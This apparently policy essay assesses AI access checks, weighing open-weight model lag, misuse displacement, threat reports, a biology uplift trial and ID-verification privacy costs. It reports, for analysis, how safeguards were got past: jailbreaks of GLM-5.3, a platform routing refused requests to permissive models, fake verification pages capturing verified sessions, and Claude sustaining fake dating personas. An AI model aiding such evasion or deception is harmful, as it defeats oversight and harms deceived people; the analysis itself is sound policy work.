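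*China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights. CAISI ran it on rented chips at one byte per weight, so the weights take up 744 gigabytes and fit easily in the memory of the eight-chip H200 server described earlier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many, according to the investor Tunguz. Z.ai has also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

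The table counts memory for the weights alone, so a working system would need somewhat more.

| Open-weight model | Weights | H200 chips, at one byte per weight | 32-gigabyte gaming cards, at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop model described earlier | 70 billion | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 6 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 20 | 44 |

The first model runs at home, and the last needs a data centre or something close to it. The middle two won't run on an ordinary PC, but a determined hobbyist could run them. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio, a desktop computer available with 512 gigabytes of memory, could hold a compressed version of GLM-5.2.

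Cost is a small obstacle to running a downloadable model. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each H200, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for a month of continuous use. Users can also pay a hosting company by the token instead of renting a whole server. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's own prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled.

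Customer checks at cloud companies can affect only models that need a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that still holds, and server-sized open models are about five months behind, a cloud check that worked perfectly would delay some users by up to seven more months.

In practice the delay would be shorter, because cloud companies can't easily tell which model a customer is running and criminals can use hosting services abroad. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to start selling each other access to open-weight models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

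### How much time a restriction buys

Even if an open model eventually catches up, a restriction may be worth having for the delay. Say a company restricts a capability at month 0 and an open-weight model matches it at month L. The check has bought L months. If defenders repair r software flaws a month during that time, they will have repaired

r × L

flaws when attackers get the same tool, up to the number they have found. With 10,000 known flaws, 500 repairs a month and a lag of five months, they would repair 2,500 and leave 7,500 open. Doubling the rate of repair would help exactly as much as doubling the lag.

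Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test so far of whether freely downloadable (open-weight) models defeat the checks. At the time, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that in "something like six months" open-weight models would match the best models at finding bugs.

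L depended on the skill. Sivesind reported on 1 July, less than three months after the restricted release, that GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model at targeted bug-finding tasks. But GLM-5.2 was much worse than Anthropic's model at the next step, building an exploit. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

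Its successor, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it too could build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. By this account, the window for exploits lasted about five months.

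Epoch AI's October figure, a lag of six to seven months, is less alarming. It puts GLM-5.3, which came out in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at exploits and weaker at other cyber tasks. Mythos Preview may therefore still have led in some kinds of attack in the autumn.

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but repairs were much slower. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The ledger may miss repairs that companies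 made to their own products, but even if the true number of fixes were ten times higher, more than half of the listed flaws would still be open.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users remain vulnerable until they install the update, so defenders need to deliver updates faster as well as fix flaws faster.

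On these figures, the restriction gave defenders a real head start, but a shortage of people to make repairs held them back more than a shortage of time. At the same pace, another five months would still have left most of the recorded flaws unrepaired.

The window argument also suggests when a check should end. Saxe complained in June that the restrictions on Mythos denied defenders the best tool just as attackers got a free one. His complaint was premature given GLM-5.2's exploit scores, but it has been stronger since GLM-5.3. Refusing Mythos Preview to an attacker who can rent a server now denies them little, while honest applicants still have to wait for approval. A company that restricts each new model and relaxes the rules as open models catch up would keep a lead of several months over them. Anthropic's decision in October to let far more people apply for Mythos models fits this pattern,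 whatever the reason for it.

A delay of a few months helps much less in biology. If defences against an engineered virus would take years, as Dario Amodei estimates, the delay would end long before they were ready. A check on closed models would then have lasting value only if nobody published an equally dangerous open model.

### Why the lag could change

The lag depends on the decisions of a few companies, nearly all of them Chinese. A joint report by the House Select Committee on the CCP and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that the leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It also cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow quickly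 even if the United States did nothing.

American companies might also lengthen the lag by stopping distillation, since the committees believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models. Identity checks would then delay open models as well as refuse individual users. The Mythos case is a reason for caution, however. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, yet an open model from Zhipu came close to its exploit skills within five months. Zhipu had copied from weaker models that were easier to access, and it presumably made advances of its own.

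### Why nobody can recall published weights

Whatever the lag, people will have access to models at least as capable as those already published. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 takes about 100 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the file fits on an ordinary hard drive. If Hugging Face deleted its copy, the others would remain.

A government could order websites to block files with a known hash, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash without noticeably changing the model. People also compress, retrain and rename models for legitimate reasons. The two committees note that a company may unknowingly be using a product built on a Chinese model, and that tracing such derived models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

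The developer also cannot repair a safeguard in copies it no longer controls. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and the committees say that anyone can remove them altogether with a few thousand dollars of computing. To stop people from running the model, an authority would have to control every machine able to hold it, including those already sold.

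### Testing before release

Proposals to close the gap therefore focus on models whose weights are not yet public. One is to test a model before its developer releases the weights, which can be done quickly. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of the model on 23 July.

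But neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing. They also had to work with the version that Moonshot hosted, which limited the tests they could run. A more thorough test would include a copy with the safeguards removed, and the developer would have to hand over the weights before release to make that possible. CAISI did not test such a copy of GLM-5.2, even though it had the weights.

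In August, Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. An analyst who spoke to Baptista and Chen, of Reuters, knew of no other Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but that promise is hard to keep once anyone can retrain the model. The delay added half a month to the window, and later results from Fasano and colleagues suggest that it did little for the safeguards.

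A test could block a release only if a law set the level of danger at which a government may refuse. An American law could bind American developers, but the most capable open models come from China, so Chinese regulators would have to apply a similar rule. Washington has not yet covered even American open models. The White House's voluntary scheme reviews some closed models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This priority is odd, because a company can still withdraw a closed model if a reviewer finds a problem late, but it can't withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

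### Limits on Chinese models

The committees' report, which their Republican chairs published on 20 November 2026, takes another approach. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing the models systematically, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

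Contractors would have to find out which models their suppliers use, and agencies would have to check the answers. Both are feasible, at least when suppliers cooperate. These rules are meant to protect American organisations from depending on Chinese models or from hidden faults in them. They would not stop a criminal, in the United States or abroad, from running GLM-5.3.

The report also calls for an American open-weight programme, because it finds that American companies choose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation with a similar purpose. A good American model would give businesses a reason to switch, but anyone could also download it without a check, and if it were better than the Chinese models it would shorten the lag. For the most capable models, the aim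 of reducing dependence on China therefore conflicts with the aim of controlling access to dangerous capabilities.

A ban on downloading Chinese models would go further than the recommendations Smalley lists. Large companies would probably comply, but enforcing the ban against individuals would mean searching computers or monitoring internet traffic for files that people can easily disguise.

### Encrypted weights

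Developers could also publish encrypted weights, using the key release or device binding described earlier. This would require suitable processors in users' computers, a key service that kept running for years, and better protection against physical attack than current hardware offers.

Developers would also have to want to encrypt their models. Many users choose open weights so that they can inspect and retrain the model, which encryption would restrict or prevent. If one company encrypted its model and a competitor released a similar one without encryption, those users would choose the competitor's, and so would anyone hoping to avoid the check.

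## Whether the checks reduce misuse

No published study seems to have measured misuse of an AI service before and after it introduced an access check. Two studies of sexual deepfakes (fake explicit images of real people) come closest.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made an image. X had already moved some image generation behind a paid subscription, which works as a weak identity check because payments leave a record. Roughly 3% of the conversations still produced a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent. Charging didn't end the abuse, but the researchers began collecting after the change, so they can't show whether the rate fell.

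*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines activity before and after legislation and a site closure, not an access check. On 28 April 2025 the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual deepfake pornography. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down. The study covers 48 weeks of activity on three other forums. It uses each forum's other pornography sections to predict how active its deepfake section would have been without these events. On all three forums, actual activity stayed at or above the prediction.

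Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mostly moved the activity elsewhere. This goes slightly beyond their data, which do not include the posts MrDeepfakes would have carried if it had stayed open. On one forum, the increase began before either event. They found no sign that any of the forums was taking images down, so the results may reflect weak enforcement as much as displacement. The study is still the best available evidence that closing one service to people may send them to another.

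### A simple model of displacement

Let s be the share of all misuse that happens on services with a check, b the share of that misuse that the check blocks or deters, and d the share of the blocked misuse that moves to a service or model without a check. Then

reduction = s × b × (1 − d)

In a made-up example, 60% of misuse happens on services with checks, the checks block half of it, and 70% of the blocked misuse moves to services without checks. Total misuse then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%. Misuse on the checked services falls by 50%, so a company that looked only at its own accounts would overstate the benefit more than fivefold.

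| Case | s | b | d | Reduction in all misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |
| More services adopt the check | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.5% |
| The check blocks nearly everyone | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 16.2% |
| Fewer people move elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Nobody moves elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 30% |

At the starting values of s and d, even a perfect check would reduce misuse by only 18%. In practice, s, d and b also affect one another. A stricter check stops people who are more determined, and they are more likely to look for another way to run a model, so d may rise with b. If more companies adopt checks, s rises and d may fall because people have fewer alternatives, but d will fall only if they can't get an open-weight model that is good enough for their purpose.

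The formula counts misuse that moves elsewhere as equally harmful, but misuse of a worse model may do less damage. If displaced misuse causes half as much harm as before, total harm in the first case falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. The result therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### Why rare, severe harms need a separate count

Suppose that in one year people use AI for 100,000 attempted frauds and one attempt to make a dangerous virus. A check that stopped 9,000 of the frauds but missed the virus attempt would reduce the number of misuses by 9%, while one that stopped only the virus attempt would reduce it by 0.001%. Almost everyone would prefer the check that stopped the virus attempt.

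The numbers in the formula also differ between the two harms. Nearly any model can write a fraudulent email, so most blocked fraudsters can switch to another model. Useful help with a virus may require one of the few best models. If so, displacement would stay low until an open-weight model caught up.

The effect of a check on a rare disaster can't be measured by waiting to see whether the disaster happens. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 1% a year and a check halved it, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 90% to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the check worked, even though halving the risk would be very valuable. For these harms, the case for a check has to be based on evidence about what the models can do and who is trying to use them.

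### What the companies' threat reports show

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks caught since February 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Both figures measure enforcement, so they go up when misuse increases and also when a company gets better at finding it.

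In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic began its identity checks in April 2026, just after the study period, so it could repeat the study with the same methods to get an approximate before-and-after comparison.

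When the companies explain how they caught someone, they usually cite the person's behaviour. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's inquiry into Russian accounts promoting a self-described expert community began with AI-generated social media posts. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the operators had hidden their location with VPNs, services that route traffic through another country.

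Some users have made misuse easier to detect by disclosing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia in which a few workers told ChatGPT what they did for a living, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

Account details did help investigators connect cases. Anthropic found that one reseller had logged in from internet addresses also used by a group of accounts the company had already banned. But none of these threat reports describes a case in which a passport or selfie exposed someone. This is weak evidence against document checks, because the reports cover people who gained access and would omit anyone who gave up when asked for a passport.

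The reports are more informative about what happens after a ban. The operator of the virology platform returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. OpenAI's 2025 report also describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban.

They also contain clear examples of displacement. The virology platform's developer changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort also used locally run Chinese models. These cases show that d is above zero, but they can't be used to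 estimate its size because both companies pick their most notable cases.

The strictest restrictions have worked better. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, but it never got the model. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Vetting can't fully explain the lack of reported misuse, because Fable is open to ordinary customers. Fable's stronger safeguards may have stopped some people, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

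### The novice biology trial

A check can prevent only the harm that AI adds, and for many kinds of misuse nobody has measured how much it adds. OpenAI found that some AI-written propaganda posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts. Taking ChatGPT away from such an operation might not change its reach much.

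The evidence is better for biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without guidance in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

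The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get through more of the steps, even when they didn't finish.

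The estimate of 1.4 implies a limit on what a check could have achieved against novices in 2025. If AI turns every 10 successes into 14, removing it prevents 4 of the 14, or 29%. A check would prevent 62% at the top of the estimate's range and nothing at the bottom, where AI would make novices less likely to succeed.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

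The trial is even less reassuring about newer models. Models in the trial often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such mistakes. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. In one case Anthropic described, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour.

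However, producing a virus requires laboratory work, unlike writing a grant application, and some of the obstacles in the trial were physical. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Better text may not remove that obstacle, so novices' success rates may not rise as fast as models' test scores, though the 2025 result may not hold for later models either.

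### Evidence from other customer checks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that developers could vet users of models with dangerous capabilities much as banks have vetted their customers for decades.

Banks' record with such checks is not encouraging. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that anti-money-laundering rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. According to figures from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. These are rough estimates, and seized money is a poor measure of deterrence, because authorities have nothing to seize if a bank's questions persuade a criminal not to open an account or not to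 commit the crime.

Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises a long review of the evidence in which Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter looked for other signs that anti-money-laundering laws work. They found no evidence that money laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but they did find that banks' reports of suspicious transactions help investigators build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and other criminals.

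Part of the failure comes from the banks, which lose business when they turn customers away. Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines for breaking the rules. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, but they are better placed in other ways. A bank sees little more than the amount and parties of a transaction, whereas an AI company can often read what the customer is trying to do. It can also limit its strictest checks to a few capabilities instead of applying them to every account. Help with investigations is the benefit most likely to carry over from banking, while deterrence remains unproven in both fields.

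Criminals have also learned to use other people's identity checks. The group that sought the unreleased Claude model sent victims to fake verification pages, which passed everything on to a real service. The victims completed a genuine check, and the criminals kept the verified session. An AI company could therefore check a valid passport and a live face and still give a criminal access.

People can get around age checks on pornography sites in a different way, by using a VPN to appear to be in a country that doesn't require them. By January 2026, 25 US states had laws in force requiring these checks, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) used VPNs to test 154 sites in Europe. One site blocked the VPNs and two checked visitors wherever they seemed to be. The other 151 did neither. The test shows that evasion is easy, but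 it didn't measure how many people do it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) adds that easy evasion tempts legislators to restrict VPNs as well.

The comparison with pornography sites fits AI companies' bans on certain countries, which people already evade with VPNs and rented servers. It fits document checks less well, because a user whose account Anthropic has flagged can't avoid the check by appearing to be somewhere else. Someone who doesn't want to show a passport can still switch to another service, as users of pornography sites can, but the other AI services may be worse.

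Many governments require SIM card registration, but a registered card keeps working after its owner sells it or a thief takes it, just as an AI account's API key does. The phone company then has the real name of someone who no longer uses the card. An AI company has a better chance of noticing the change, because a stolen key may suddenly be used for a very different kind of work.

Firms that make DNA to order offer a closer parallel to trusted access programmes. Those that screen orders check both the customer and the genetic sequence, so they can treat an unusual order from an established virology laboratory differently from the same order from a stranger. They have an advantage over AI companies because they can compare a sequence with those of known pathogens and must send a physical parcel to an address. But in both industries, a refused customer can look for a supplier that doesn't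 screen.

### Refusals, monitoring and repairs

The value of an identity check depends partly on how well other measures prevent the same harm. Refusals built into a model have the advantage of applying to everyone, including someone with a stolen key. One hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media.

Refusals can limit misuse without ending it. Anthropic's filters kept blocking a researcher who was planning work on bird flu that could spread between mammals, so the researcher did all of the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help. The existing account checks did little to limit the misuse, because the researcher had signed up with an automatically generated username and a private email service.

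Filters do much worse when the same request has good and bad uses. Another researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a program for optimising them. The stated purpose was developing painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that cause paralysis. Anthropic's filter let the work through by design. The company concludes that no filter can prevent the harm in such cases without also blocking the benefits, and that the only safe way to offer these capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

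It is right about the limits of filters, but its cases don't show that identity checks would do better. Most of the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. A document check would have confirmed that they were who they said they were. It would mainly have helped Anthropic enforce its rules about countries and institutions, which may be a reasonable proxy for risk.

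Monitoring can catch patterns that no single request reveals. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The deception was recognisable only from the operation as a whole, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

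Identity checks are useful in support of monitoring. An attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over many accounts, and a company that can't link the accounts will miss the pattern. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore suggests stronger identity or payment checks, which make monitoring more effective by making disposable accounts more expensive. But monitoring also requires the company to keep data, and the virology platform hid its users' requests by using a service under which Anthropic retained none.

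Checks may push attackers to other models, but that doesn't weaken the target's own defences. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report relied mostly on familiar methods: stolen passwords, phishing, unpatched equipment and common website flaws. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of them. For these attacks, money spent on faster patching and better passwords may well prevent more harm than money spent on identity checks, though no study has compared the two directly. Faster patching wouldn't help victims of romance scams or deepfakes.

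### What an informative trial would look like

To test whether an identity check reduces misuse, an AI company could introduce it in stages. It would randomly assign users who met its criteria for the check to be asked either immediately or three months later. Reviewers would then look for misuse in both groups without knowing which group each account belonged to.

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 of these users commit serious misuse within three months, and that the check halves the rate. The company would need about 23,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. A large service could manage that. If the rate were 2 in a million, it would need about 23.5 million in each group, which is another reason such trials can't show whether checks make rare disasters less likely.

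The trial would also have to account for people who move between the groups. Suppose each group starts with 100 abusers, and the check drives 30 of those in the checked group to open new accounts that are assigned to the unchecked group. The company would count 70 abusers in one group and 130 in the other and see a 46% reduction, although total misuse hadn't changed. It could limit this error by assigning everyone in a country or a cluster of linked accounts to the same group, but the trial would then need more users.

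To measure displacement to other services, the company would need its competitors' help. OpenAI, Anthropic and others could look for the same technical traces on their own systems, as they already do in some investigations. Researchers could track resellers' prices and traffic on criminal forums, using the kind of comparison that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro made. These methods would miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so the result would still overstate the benefit somewhat. The company should also count the honest users who failed the check or gave up, since stopping ten criminals would look very different if the check also stopped 10,000 customers.

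For severe harms, a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, but with a third group, would be more useful. One group would have the best closed model without restrictions, another the best open-weight model, and the third only the internet. The gap between the first two groups would measure how much help a person loses when a company turns them away, and the gap between the last two would measure how much help open-weight models provide that no company's check can remove.

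A new trial would have to be much bigger than the 2025 one. If 6.6% of people with only the internet succeeded, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people in each of three groups, or 960 in all. Counting how many steps each person completed would reduce the number of people needed, because it uses information from the many who don't finish. Cybersecurity would be cheaper to test than biology, since participants would need only a computer and an isolated network to attack.

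## What the checks cost in privacy, and what cryptography can save

An identity check burdens honest users even when it stops abusers. Users hand over documents that a thief may later steal, and their conversations become easier to trace to them. Some people may ask fewer questions as a result, and others can't pass the check at all. Cryptography can reduce several of these problems by letting people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without giving a name.

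### A legal name attached to private conversations

People often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants included sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health in their prompts, often to get personalised answers. It also discusses concerns about surveillance and prosecution. According to the paper, there was no known evidence that popular chatbots proactively watch their users, but police can demand a user's data and companies are legally obliged to comply.

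A user with a free account and a throwaway email address has some privacy, because the company may not know who she is. A document check removes that privacy, but it changes less for subscribers, whose payment cards usually carry their names.

When Anthropic checks a Claude user through Persona, the two companies' published terms show who holds each part of the record.

| Data | Who holds it | For how long |
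|---|---|---|
| Photos of the document and the user's face | Persona | As long as Anthropic instructs |
| Measurements of the face | Persona | Until the check ends, or up to three years after the user's last contact with Persona, as Anthropic instructs |
| Conversations | Anthropic | Five years, if the user lets Anthropic train on them |

The three-year limit comes from Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* and covers the measurements but not the photos. Anthropic's help page doesn't give the period Anthropic has chosen for either. Persona is more cautious with age checks, where by default it deletes everything as soon as it has a result, although its business customers can tell it to keep some data for investigating fraud.

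A check can collect more than a passport and a selfie. Depending on the method, Persona may record the user's IP address, how long they took and whether they copied and pasted their answers. It may compare their details with records at credit bureaus, utility companies and mobile phone networks. Persona says it never tells these sources why it is asking.

Keeping identity records separate from conversations limits what one theft exposes. Someone who broke into Persona would get images of passports and faces but no conversations. The separation gives much less protection against Anthropic or a court, because Anthropic can open the verification records through Persona's platform.

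### Leaks from companies that handle documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers had stolen photos of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord blamed a breach at 5CA, an outside company, and said it affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. A company can delete documents promptly after an automated check and still overlook the copies its support team keeps from users who complained.

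A much bigger leak became public in September 2026, when a criminal service called Nexus offered scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The scans came from IDScan.net, which checks documents for businesses such as banks, gun shops and cannabis retailers. The stolen data also included 10 million identity cards, more than 3 million travel documents or foreign IDs, and at least 579,000 medical cards, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026).

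The intruder had access from April to September. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, explains that there was so much to steal because IDScan.net kept every record by default. Shops on its cheapest plan had to pay more for the option to delete their customers' documents.

These scans came from shop counters and kiosks, so they don't show that AI companies' checks are as prone to leaks. But a leak at one company can weaken checks elsewhere. The sample Krebs examined included infrared and ultraviolet images of his own licence, which forgers could use to reproduce its hidden security features. Anthropic refuses scans and photocopies, so a criminal would still need to make a physical card and might also have to pass the live selfie check.

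On 23 November six members of Congress wrote to five identity-check companies, including Persona, asking how they store, share and delete data. The lawmakers also warned that foreign adversaries can increasingly infer how Americans behave from commercial data linked to government credentials (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). A list of verified chatbot users would create such a link even if it didn't include their conversations.

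Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst who follows the industry, told Krebs that the mistake is archiving scans when the business only needs a yes or no. His group looked at 26 companies that read or check identity documents and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep the images. He added that recent American laws have done far more to require checks than to require deletion. Texas makes companies destroy face measurements within a year, but that deadline doesn't cover a photo of a licence.

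### Legal demands for data

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025, according to the company's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for each period. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the figures for early 2026.

| Period | Requests for conversations | Requests for other data | Emergency requests | Total |
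|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 | 794 |

Requests for conversations rose elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic received two such requests in the same six months, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times.

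These numbers are tiny for services with so many users, and some of the people involved were presumably serious criminals. But an identity check would let police learn more from each request. They could get the legal name and photograph of a user whose conversation disturbed them, or ask whether a person they already had a name for has an account.

Private lawsuits can force companies to disclose even more. In January 2026, a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March, a judge ordered the company to hand over another 88 million logs of the model's output (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The 20 million logs were de-identified, but de-identification can miss identifying details that users typed into their prompts.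 When a civil demand targets a particular user, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify that user before disclosing anything, where the law allows.

### Whether people ask less when someone may be watching

No study seems to have measured what people stop asking a chatbot after an identity check. The nearest evidence concerns what people search for and read online. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how the US government monitored internet use. Jon Penney's research, summarised in Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), found that views of Wikipedia articles about terrorist groups and their methods then fell by nearly 30%. Penney found a larger fall for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially private.

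The economist Catherine Tucker and a co-author studied Google searches in ten of America's main trading partners after the same revelations. Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* reports that people searched less both for terms that might interest a government, such as "anthrax", and for personal ones, such as "eating disorder". The second result matters more for chatbots, because someone with an eating disorder has nothing to fear from the police but may still not want a record of their questions.

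A company's policy can have a similar but smaller effect. In March 2012 Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services. Sensitive searches fell by about 3% to 7% relative to ordinary ones for a month or two, and health searches fell most.

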